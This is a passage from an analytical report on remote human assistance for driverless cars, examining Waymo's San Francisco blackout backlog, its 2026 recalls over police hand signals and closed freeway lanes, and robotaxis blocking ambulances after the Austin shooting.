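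To study workload, Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, had 24 people watch three, five, seven or nine simulated cars and decide which needed help from a separate remote operator. Participants understood the situation best with five cars. With only three, they tended to intervene when nothing was wrong. The paper's abstract reports that people could manage temporary surges to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's press release on the study, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports that performance with nine dropped considerably.

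The average response took 13 seconds, even though participants were already watching the cars. Waymo's assistants handle one request at a time instead of watching a fleet, so the ideal of five cars doesn't apply to them. A second analysis of the experiment is more relevant. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) found that participants intervened 92% of the time when a car's message asked for help and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. People mostly followed the car's own assessment, which is usually sensible but is circular if the person is supposed to correct the car.

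The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, whether or not it needed help (a strong correlation of 0.83). Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to a preference for acting over waiting. An assistant looking at a Waymo stopped in a traffic lane might feel similar pressure to get it moving, but this is an extrapolation, because intervening in the experiment meant calling another operator, not sending the car on.

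Handling several requests at once also makes the work harder. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people 120 seconds to guide between one and four simulated cars through road works. Participants could handle several requests at once but performed worse. They preferred choosing from paths the system offered to drawing their own by dragging the mouse. Dragging also resolved the fewest requests. The simulated cars avoided collisions but did not check whether a path led out of the road works, so a bad choice could leave a car stuck even though it detected no danger.

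Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that adding a rear-view video feed worsened people's understanding of a remote scene. People made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video in a headset than when they watched it on a screen. Displays seem to help most when they direct attention to what matters for the decision.

### Safeguards and the time they cost

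The operator could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. In the earlier example, a car at 50% would then face a risk of 0.04%, which is below the 0.1% limit. If each assistant takes eight seconds, asking one after the other takes 16 seconds. Asking both at once takes as long as the slower answer but uses the same staff time.

The calculation assumes that the two people make independent mistakes, but they may not if they look at the same unclear picture. If half of all wrong answers came from a poor view that misled everyone, the second opinion would cut the risk only from 2% to about 1%. Hiding the first answer from the second assistant would help, as would providing a different camera angle or a few seconds of earlier video.

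Software could also provide the second opinion. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an AI model that describes a car's surroundings and rates from 0 to 10 how urgently the car needs human help. It took an average of 4.4 seconds per answer. In 12% of cases, it rated the urgency too low or more than two points too high. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested it with human operators.

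FleetAgent would be a poor check on the school bus question because, to save bandwidth, it receives a list of the objects the car has detected instead of camera images. If the car has misread the stop arm, the list will contain the same mistake. A more independent check would need the images. In the researchers' setup, these take up about 25 megabytes per request and take nearly a second to send over a public 5G network. The general-purpose models they tested on such images then took between 6 and 13 seconds to answer.

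Waymo could replace the single question with two, one about the type of vehicle and one about its signals. With the questions, the car could send a close-up of the bus and a short clip, because a flashing light may be dark in any one frame. It could also mark where it thinks it has seen a red light or a stop arm. Reading this might take the assistant a few extra seconds. The boxes in Schrank and colleagues' experiment added about five seconds.

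A message such as "probably not loading" could encourage an assistant to agree with a car that is wrong, because people tend to follow the car. Bogg and Birrell suggest that a car should send a reassuring message when it is working as expected, but not when it is unsure. For a school bus, the car should probably show the assistant its images and detections but leave out its conclusion until the assistant has answered.

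**The assistant's answers could only make the car more cautious.** Under this rule, a "Yes" would keep the car stopped, and even after a "No" it would wait until it saw the stop arms fold in or the bus drive away. This would have prevented the pass on East Oltorf Street unless the car had also misread the bus when deciding to leave. The added wait would usually be no longer than children take to board, and the law already requires every driver to wait that long.

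A rule that advice can never make a car less cautious would not work for remote assistance in general. Cars often ask for help because they need permission to do something they would otherwise avoid, such as driving around a blocked lane, and many would stay stuck under this rule. Even if the rule applied only to school buses, a car might mistake a parked, empty bus for one that is loading and block the lane for hours. A workable version would hold the car for perhaps a minute and then release it only if two assistants agreed that the bus was not loading. A car that misread a parked bus would then block the lane for roughly a minute and a quarter.

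## When many cars need help at once

A minute's wait for a second opinion on a school bus does little harm when only one car is waiting. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco while hundreds of Waymos were on the city's roads. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo's cars could handle a dark traffic light by themselves, but some stopped to check with a remote assistant, and the answers came too slowly.

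### The blackout, hour by hour

When a junction's signals lose power, it works as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo designed its cars to follow this rule, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and wrote that they had worked in smaller outages.

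The California Public Utilities Commission asked about the stalled cars in proceeding R.25-08-013, its review of the rules for driverless passenger service. On January 9, a Waymo representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed some figures in a written response. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) include records from the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The following timeline comes from these two filings.

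| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo's own facilities have lost power, and it starts calling cars back to the depot |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near Natoma and 7th Streets; a disabled Waymo on the way delays it by 40 minutes |
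| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car that is keeping a fire crew from a burning building, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of driverless-car trouble than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

The worst two hours for the city therefore came after the suspension. Once the rides ended, the cars still had to find a parking space or get back to a depot, often past more dark signals. Waymo directed them to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves so they wouldn't all join the traffic at once.

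Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the rest, which the SFMTA puts at up to 64.

These figures are a rough guide to the harm. Waymo points out that they include cars caught in ordinary congestion and cars retrieved from parking spots outside the flow of traffic. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objects that a stop much shorter than two minutes can cause a long backup at a junction without signals. It also lists figures Waymo left out, which anyone would need to reconstruct the queue: the number of confirmation requests, how long the answers took, and how many cars stalled at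 intersections while waiting.

The city's count is much lower. It recorded 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked Muni vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The SFMTA thinks many more incidents went unreported because its staff had more urgent work.

Waymo and the city also disagree about when the trouble started. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the Board of Supervisors that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. The car that blocked the street at the substation at 2:20 p.m. supports Carroll's account, but the fleet could still have been mostly working then. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved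 its cars, while the city documented at least four.

Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The hotline had failed before, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

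The blackout, which Waymo called a "novel challenge", was new in scale, but city officials had raised the problem with the commission in August 2023. Their presentation, *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), listed traffic signal outages among the situations where driverless cars needed to communicate faster. The officials also warned that exchanges between the cars and their remote advisors took too long.

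### How the backlog grows

The request numbers in this example are assumed because Waymo's are unavailable. Suppose 70 assistants are on duty, the figure The Star reported for Waymo's entire fleet in February 2026, and each request takes one minute. They can then clear 70 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each send a request every three minutes, about 333 requests arrive per minute, so the backlog initially grows by about 263 a minute.

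It can't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't reach the next dark signal and ask again. If N cars each drive for T minutes between requests, and the assistants answer c requests a minute, the number of cars standing still after t minutes is roughly:

(N − cT) · (1 − e^(−t/T))

With the numbers above, about 500 cars are stopped after three minutes and 760 after ten, and the number levels off at 790. By then each car waits about 11 minutes for a one-minute answer, drives for three minutes and stops again.

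The actual evening was much milder, with the 829 cars averaging fewer than two long stops each in 11 hours. But the same mechanism could explain why the fleet apparently coped for most of the afternoon and then got into difficulty so quickly. When requests start arriving faster than the assistants can answer them, a line forms within minutes, even if hardly anyone was waiting before. The surge also began around sunset, when a junction without power becomes harder to interpret, though Waymo did not give this as a reason.

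Staffing for average demand offers little protection when many cars need help at once. If 3,000 cars each need help once every 100 minutes, for unrelated reasons, they send an average of 30 requests a minute. The total stays fairly steady, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. A minute with more than 50 requests would be rare, so 70 assistants would seem more than enough. But if a power cut causes a thousand of those cars to request help at the same time, demand rises to more than ten times the average. No one could have predicted that level from records of ordinary days.

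Better software can make this worse. If cars need less help on a normal day, an operator can reasonably employ fewer assistants per car. But the size of a surge depends on how many cars are in the affected area and how they respond to the shared problem, and Waymo's fleet has grown considerably since the blackout. Because Waymo's assistants take requests from a common pool, a blackout in San Francisco could presumably also delay answers to cars in Phoenix.

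### When the connection fails

In August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis stopped together in North Beach. Tandon and colleagues list the stall as a control failure, but Cruise said that a large music festival had congested the mobile network and delayed the connection to its cars. The festival, Outside Lands, was in Golden Gate Park, on the other side of the city, so it is unclear why the network would have failed in North Beach. But if Cruise was right, an assistant could have been free the whole time but unable to reach the cars.

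A driverless car sends its camera images to a cell tower over the uplink, which it shares with nearby phones. A crowd posting videos can therefore leave less capacity for the car. If congestion cut the car's share to 2 megabits per second, each of the uncompressed 25-megabyte image sets that Peng and colleagues sent in about a second would take 100 seconds. A 40-kilobyte list of detected objects would take only about 0.2 seconds. Operators compress their video, so real delays would be shorter, but an assistant needs images to judge a street, and a car can compress them only so far.

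A shortage of assistants and a poor connection need largely different remedies. Hiring more assistants would not have helped in North Beach. To cope with a poor connection, an operator can use several mobile networks at once, pay for priority on them, or send a few still images when video won't go through. It can also design its cars to clear the lane without waiting for a reply. A very slow connection may be worse than none, because a car that detects it has lost contact can start its fallback, while one that is still connected may keep waiting.

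The December blackout may have caused both a surge in requests and a loss of cellular connections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, but Waymo's account mentions only the number of requests. Tesla (2026) told the commission that Waymo had "conceded" that demand exceeded the capacity of its remote staff. Waymo's filing says only that requests were well above their usual volume and that answers took longer than usual. Tesla's reading is probably right, though Tesla is a competitor. Tesla also said that its own cars in San Francisco completed every ride that day, but those cars had human drivers.

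Waymo's logs could show whether the network or staffing delayed help. Network problems would lengthen the time between a car sending a request and the office receiving it, while staffing problems would lengthen the time between the office receiving the request and an assistant opening it.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The same illustration allows a rough comparison of the possible fixes. Each row changes only what it names.

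| Situation | Cars waiting on the road at any time | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars, a request every 3 minutes, 70 assistants | 790 | 11 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 580 | 4 minutes |
| A request every 6 minutes | 580 | 8 minutes |
| A request every 12 minutes | 160 | 2 minutes |
| Half the cars parked | 290 | 4 minutes |
| Half the cars parked and a request every 12 minutes | About 40 | 1 minute |

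**Reducing confirmation requests** is the most powerful change in the table, and it needs no extra staff. Its risk depends on how often the checks prevented a mistake. If assistants almost always told the car to go ahead, the checks mostly added delay, but if they regularly told it to wait, dropping the checks would send cars into junctions they had misjudged. Waymo has not published how often assistants gave each answer. The Taxi Workers Alliance relays witness reports of Waymos driving through dark intersections without stopping that evening. These reports are anecdotes from social media, but they are a reason to want Waymo's figures before reducing the checks.

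**Fleet-wide instructions.** Hundreds of cars were sending nearly the same question, and an operator can answer it once by telling every car in a district that the power is out. Each car can then treat a black signal as dark, rather than as a light its camera may have missed, but it still has to work out from what it sees who goes first at a particular junction. An error in the instruction also reaches every car. Power often returns block by block, so someone has to keep the boundary of the outage up to date, and cars have to obey any working signal inside it.

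Ranking requests by urgency doesn't change the total number of waiting cars, but it can greatly shorten the wait for the most urgent ones. If 5% of requests in the first row went straight to the front of the queue, those cars would get an answer in about a minute, and the others would wait only about half a minute longer.

The hard part is choosing which cars to help. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis in the December images were blocking others. It suggested that clearing the gridlock could mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. For example, the fifth car in a line may request help when only the first can move, so a person or software has to assess all five together.

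Automatic urgency scores do not solve this yet. The scale that Peng and colleagues used to train FleetAgent gives 0 to a plan that is safe and efficient, 5 to one that is safe but inefficient, and 10 to an immediate danger. A stationary car with an ambulance behind it could easily score 5, because staying put endangers nobody nearby. The researchers also penalized scores that were too low more strictly than scores that were slightly too high. That is sensible on a quiet day, but in a surge, too many high scores would leave the assistants with another long line. If someone answers it, a call from a 911 dispatcher is probably a better signal of urgency than anything the car can calculate.

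**Reserve staff.** In the illustration, answering everyone at once would take about 250 assistants, and 180 of them would be reserves who had to be ready to start within minutes for a rare event. Calling in people from home could help in the second hour of a blackout but would do little in the first ten minutes. Reserves may be more useful on the hotline, where a handful of extra people could have answered 31 calls, and in the crews that retrieve cars.

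Those crews will matter more as companies introduce cars without steering wheels. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) notes that San Francisco's emergency workers have moved many stalled cars using the controls inside. They would need a tow truck to move a car without those controls, and a fleet-wide failure could require dozens of tow trucks on streets that are already jammed.

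Parking half the fleet early cuts the number of cars waiting for help by more than half, because the remaining cars also get answers sooner. This works for almost any problem that affects many cars at once, including ones the operator has not thought of. But the cars need somewhere to go, and they have to get there while traffic is still moving. On December 20, Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after requests surged. When Waymo pulls cars back for a disruption that turns out to be minor, it also loses fares and riders lose their transport.

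### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had begun alerting staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, and had given them a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context and reduces their requests. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. Its January filing mentions a round-the-clock team of incident managers and more than 100 specialists on call, but no increase in the number of remote assistants or hotline staff.

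Marking the region addresses the cause of the surge and seems better than the alert, which will probably come late because it depends on the requests themselves. In the illustration, half the fleet has stopped within three minutes. There were earlier warnings on December 20. Signals had been dark since noon, the substation was burning by 2:20 p.m., and Waymo's own facilities had lost power by about 3 p.m. An operator could have marked the region in response to any of these, two hours or more before the surge.

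Supervisors at a March 2 hearing doubted that the promised changes were enough (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*). Missy Cummings of George Mason University had already argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's proceeding to address.

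On May 1, while reviewing Waymo's plan to expand in California, the commission's staff asked for the company's procedures for protecting riders during operational disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the blackout and the risk of cars blocking its trolley tracks. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff approved the plan on August 14. They found that the objection raised policy questions outside their review, and left road safety to the Department of Motor Vehicles. They reviewed whether Waymo's written plan met the requirements, but did not test how the fleet would perform in another surge.

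Later events have tested parts of Waymo's response under different conditions. Congestion and flat batteries caused the gridlock of July 4, 2026, so marking a blackout would not have prevented it. But the gridlock suggests that Waymo still had trouble getting cars out of an area before the streets filled up.

The storm of November 18, 2026, was a better test of withdrawing cars early. Waymo said it watched the storm approach and withdrew some of its cars before stopping Bay Area rides at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars had caused traffic jams. The early withdrawal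 may partly explain why there was far less disruption than in December, but a flood stops cars only on certain streets, and a forecast gives an operator hours of warning, unlike a substation fire.

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test those plans. Waymo could easily run part of such an exercise on a day when it had spare staff to cover the real cars. It could replay recorded requests to its assistants at several times the normal rate and measure how long the hundredth car would have waited.

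## Police directing traffic and the Waymo recall of November 2026

When signals fail or an event fills the streets, a police officer may direct traffic at a junction by hand. Drivers have to follow the officer, even if a working traffic light shows otherwise. On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA because its cars did not always follow officers' directions correctly. It filed another the same day because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. Each recall covers 4,488 cars, which run the fifth and sixth generations of the company's automated driving system.

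### The officer who disappeared from view

Rivers describes the problem at hand-controlled junctions as cars failing to stay stopped for police signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that the recall followed a collision, before which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and then something had briefly hidden the officer from the car. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car obeyed the officer, then moved off when it lost sight of them. If so, better gesture recognition alone would not have prevented the crash, because the software had already interpreted the gesture correctly.

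Waymo finished updating the software on November 6 and filed the recall 13 days later. The update is meant to make the cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel, but Claims Journal does not explain what changed.

It also does not say where or when the collision happened. One candidate is a crash in Austin in May 2026, which Waymo reported to NHTSA (2026). Police officers were directing traffic at a junction. A westbound Waymo stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove in. An officer had directed a southbound car to enter, and the two cars collided while the Waymo was slowing to yield. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing. Waymo's report does not mention a hidden officer, so this may be a different collision.

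Drivers at a stop sign wait for cross traffic to clear, but at a junction under police control, a gap may exist only because an officer is about to send someone else through it. The report on the Austin crash doesn't specify whether an officer had waved the Waymo forward. It does record that the car was inside its operational design domain, so Waymo expected its system to handle a junction like this one.

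### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

The freeway recall was Waymo's second of the year for much the same fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted for the first recall, attributes the fault to two possible causes: the software failed to recognize a construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, a car could enter a closed lane to avoid another hazard.

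| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 | A Waymo enters a freeway construction zone, the first event in the earlier recall |
| May | Waymo suspends freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places |
| June 13 | NHTSA receives the first recall, for 3,871 cars |
| June 16 | Waymo starts updating the software to detect and avoid construction zones |
| June 25 | Freeway driving resumes |
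| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 17 | The state announces the ban, and Waymo says it has restricted freeway driving elsewhere too |

The June dates come from *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of NHTSA's recall record. The 11 incidents in the fall show that the June update did not solve the problem, though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. Judging whether the update helped would require knowing how far the cars drove on freeways before and after it. Koopman had already criticized Waymo in response to the June recall in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, noting that the company apparently took no immediate action after the first event in April.

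California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban by changing Waymo's deployment permit. It called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited two recent incidents, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In one, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates this to November 5, which would put it among the first eight incidents of the fall.

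In the other incident, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, with patrol cars flashing their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that this lets crews remove debris or clear a crash ahead. A Waymo tried to pass, briefly driving onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan doubted that getting past would have ended very badly, since the cars are good at avoiding collisions, but a car that gets past a traffic break enters a stretch of road that workers believe is clear of traffic.

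The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway driving in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company said it was working with state officials to resume. Keeping the cars off freeways is the interim remedy until Waymo has a software fix.

That approach would not work for junctions where police direct traffic. Freeways are on the map, but police can take control of any junction within minutes of a crash or a power cut, so the car has to be able to deal with an officer there.

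### From a raised arm to a decision

Following an officer's signal takes several steps, and a mistake at any of them can make the car move incorrectly. If a system got each of five steps right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 77% of the time.

Driverless cars constantly detect people, and must then decide whether any of them has authority over traffic. Tandon and colleagues list the clues human drivers use, such as uniforms, flashing lights, barricades and temporary signs. Police officers, road workers and traffic guards can all take control of a street. But a pedestrian hailing a friend may raise an arm in the same way as an officer, and Hogan asks what a car should do if someone who isn't an officer waves it through a red light.

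A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how hard this step is. Suppose a car passes 10,000 people for each one who is directing traffic, and any single clue is 100 times as common among people directing traffic as among everyone else.

| What the car has detected | Chance that the person is directing traffic |
|---|---|
| A raised arm | 1% |
| A raised arm and a high-visibility vest | 50% |
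| Both, and the person is standing in the middle of the junction | 99% |

A careful car will obey "stop" on much weaker evidence of authority than "go". Stopping for an impostor usually causes only a short delay. If that is a tenth as bad as ignoring a real officer's order to stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of real authority is above 9%, so two clues are enough. Driving through a red light for an impostor could kill someone. If that is 100 times as bad as ignoring a real officer's wave, the chance of real authority must be about 99%, and all three clues are barely enough. The car will therefore sometimes frustrate an officer who is waving it on. The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent, but they may occur together for other reasons, as when a construction worker wears a vest and stands in the road without directing anyone.

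The third step is to read the gesture, which is a movement over time. A single image of an outstretched arm may show an order to stop or the start of a wave.

The system then has to determine whom the gesture is for. Two cars side by side in neighboring lanes are only about seven degrees apart as seen by an officer 30 meters away, and the officer can't use eye contact to show which car is meant when it has no driver. Having several officers present, as in the Austin crash, makes this harder because a wave from one may be meant for traffic on another street.

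Finally, the car has to put the officer's instruction ahead of the rules it would otherwise follow. An officer may send cars through a red light, stop them in the middle of a junction or direct them into a lane they would not normally use. Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual division into perception, planning and control does not explicitly model this kind of compliance. Some instructions may also conflict with the operator's limits. Hogan gives the example of a detour onto a highway where the robotaxi isn't allowed to go. The car would then have to either refuse a lawful order or drive outside its permitted domain.

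### Keeping an instruction in force

The recall also suggests that a driverless car must keep following an officer's instruction after the gesture ends. An officer who has stopped a line of cars may turn to face another street, or a passing bus may block the car's view of the officer. In 2022, a robotaxi that San Francisco police had stopped for driving without headlights moved forward after the officer walked away. It may have treated the officer's departure as permission to leave.

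Suppose an officer changes the instruction at random, every 30 seconds on average. Once the officer is out of view, the chance that the last instruction still holds is 90% after three seconds, 72% after ten and 37% after thirty. So a car that drops the instruction as soon as the officer disappears discards information that is probably still correct.

The software could treat an officer's "stop" as in force until it sees the officer release the car, and discard a "go" if the car has not entered the junction within a second or two. This would probably have prevented the collision that led to the recall, if the car had been waiting at the officer's order. However, a car may then stay stopped after the officer has left, so the software needs another way to end the order. It could look for signs that the traffic signals control the junction again, such as traffic from every direction obeying them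 through a full cycle.

### What a recognition score leaves out

Engineers can test gesture recognition by counting how many labeled video clips the software classifies correctly. This score mostly measures the third step. If every clip shows one officer in clear view, the test does not cover whether the software mistakes ordinary pedestrians for officers, can tell which car the officer is directing, or keeps following an instruction when a passing bus blocks its view of the officer.

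The choice of clips matters just as much. Tandon and colleagues note that rare situations are poorly represented in the data used to train driverless cars, and test data can have the same gap. If clips of the same officers appear in training and testing, the score may partly reflect what the model learned about how those officers move. Officers in another city, at night or in rain gear could be much harder to read. A good score is still useful, because a car that cannot read a clear gesture will also fail at the later steps of the task. But a test of the whole task would have to put the car at a junction with several officers, other traffic and something that blocks the view.

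The draft standard IEEE P3474 may help with this. It proposes typical encounters between people and autonomous systems, and measures of whether the system behaves in ways people can understand and predict. When police direct traffic, one useful measure would be how often the officer has to repeat a signal.

### What officials report and how Waymo replies

Cities have complained about more than misread gestures. According to Tandon and colleagues, San Francisco's transportation agency has reported cars that intruded on emergency scenes, behaved unpredictably near first responders and were complicated for them to take over. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found hundreds of alleged incidents of various kinds in public records, lawsuits and videos. San Francisco officials told CNN that officers often have to help with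 stalled robotaxis, and residents described close calls with crossing guards. Austin leaders complained that the cars obstructed emergency operations, including by blocking the ambulance in March.

Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. It also said it had cut the number of emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half. Fewer calls should save police time, but they don't affect whether the cars obey officers in the street.

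The comparison with all rides is also not very informative, because most rides never pass an officer directing traffic. If one in 2,000 did, 500,000 rides a week would include 250 encounters. If the cars got five of those wrong, the failures would affect 0.001% of rides but 2% of encounters, and the second figure matters more to a police department.

Nobody outside the company can calculate that figure. If an officer jumps clear of a car that ignored a signal, there is no crash, so the incident may never appear in federal crash data. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill failed. California now lets police cite the operators of driverless cars, which could produce a partial record if officers have time to write the citations.

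### When a remote assistant can help

A remote assistant can supply some of the judgment the car lacks. People are good at telling a police officer from a man in a yellow jacket, and Waymo's assistants can rewind the video to see what an officer signaled before a truck blocked the view. But the video comes from the car's own cameras, so the assistant can't see what the officer is doing behind the truck.

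Whether an answer arrives in time depends on how early the car requests help. At 25 miles per hour, a car that detects an officer from 100 meters away reaches the junction in about nine seconds, so an answer that takes eight seconds arrives just in time. If the car requests help only after it has stopped at the front of the line, the officer may already be waving at it. Suppose the officer gives each direction 20 seconds and a car passes every two seconds. An eight-second wait then means four fewer cars get through in that lane, and a 25-second wait means none do.

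A late answer can also be dangerous. If an assistant sees the officer wave and replies "go", the officer may be waving through the cross street by the time the car moves, and a car that could not read the first wave can't check whether it still applies. As in a crowd, assistants are more useful for facts that last. They can report that the officer controls the junction, that the car should ignore the traffic light, or that the person in the vest is a surveyor. The car's own software still has to follow each gesture as it comes.

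A car could instead follow the vehicle ahead, which often works. But this fails when the officer stops traffic right behind that vehicle. The driver ahead may also be breaking the law, as several human drivers were when they passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin.

The Waymo in the November recall may have been confident that it was free to go, and so had no reason to request help. A blackout that puts officers at dozens of junctions is also likely to cause a peak in requests, which can leave cars waiting minutes for an assistant. Tandon and colleagues point out that first responders make decisions within seconds. California's 30-second limit for answering the emergency hotline is short by the standards of the December blackout, but an officer alone at a busy junction can't wait that long on the phone while directing traffic.

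## The Austin shooting of March 2026 and emergency avoidance zones

Early on March 1, 2026, an Austin police officer responding to a mass shooting had to stop and move a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance. Austin already had a way to request an emergency avoidance zone, a geofenced area that an operator tells its cars to leave or avoid during an emergency. The request did not keep the cars away that night. California has since legally required operators to act on similar requests within set time limits, although the limits cover less than they seem to.

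### Two blockages in one night

A gunman opened fire near Buford's Backyard Beer Garden, a bar in the nightlife district on West Sixth Street, and the first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 were injured, according to The Austin Chronicle. Police Chief Lisa Davis said officers and paramedics responded within 57 seconds, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

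After the shooting, someone nearby hailed a Waymo. The company said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* that the car detected a blocked road as it approached the pickup spot and began a U-turn. Waymo said another ambulance appeared during the turn, and the car "briefly yielded". Roger Patterson, a commander with Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services (EMS), said the car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street at roughly 2:06 a.m., about eight minutes after the first call. The ambulance took another route.

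Drivers are supposed to get out of an ambulance's way, usually by pulling over and stopping. A car halfway through a U-turn would block the road if it stopped, so it should finish the turn first. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* described the Waymo as stuck between two simultaneous tasks. Koopman told the outlet that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", the kind of situation where machine learning does worst.

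Axios reconstructed the officer's part from a bystander's video of nearly two minutes:

1. The officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the side of the car with a cellphone to reach Waymo's specialists.
2. About 30 seconds later, the officer gained access and climbed into the front seat.
3. It took nearly another minute to disengage the automated driving system, with Waymo's help, and drive the car into a parking garage.

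*Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reports that the officer can be heard telling Waymo's representative that the car needed to move. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes.

The second blockage received much less attention, but it may have been worse. Minutes after the first, firefighters set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets, then found four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes said that firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

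FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* describes a video from that night of another Waymo, which had frozen because of all the people on foot. It is unclear whether this was one of the cars at Guadalupe. If it was, the crowd may have stopped the first car, and the others may have been waiting behind it.

### Whether the delay did any harm

In Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), EMS spokesperson Christa Stedman said the first blockage had briefly interfered with access for one ambulance, "without a significant impact to patient care or overall response operations". She added that crews train for this type of scenario. EMS Chief Robert Luckritz also did not believe the blockage had affected patient outcomes.

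This is plausible. If Davis's figure is right, the first paramedics had been there for about seven minutes when the car stopped on Nueces Street, and the blocked ambulance could go around. A mass shooting also draws many crews, so a delay to one matters less than on an ordinary call with a single ambulance.

The evidence that patients were unaffected is weaker for the second blockage. Stedman and Luckritz were speaking in March about the car in the video, and The Austin Chronicle likewise links the finding of no effect on patients to the blockage on Nueces Street. News reports do not cover how many ambulances waited at Guadalupe, how long they waited, or whether any had patients on board. The city's reviews may include these details. Qadri (2026), in *April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles*, told fellow council members to expect after-action reviews from the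 public safety departments at that meeting.

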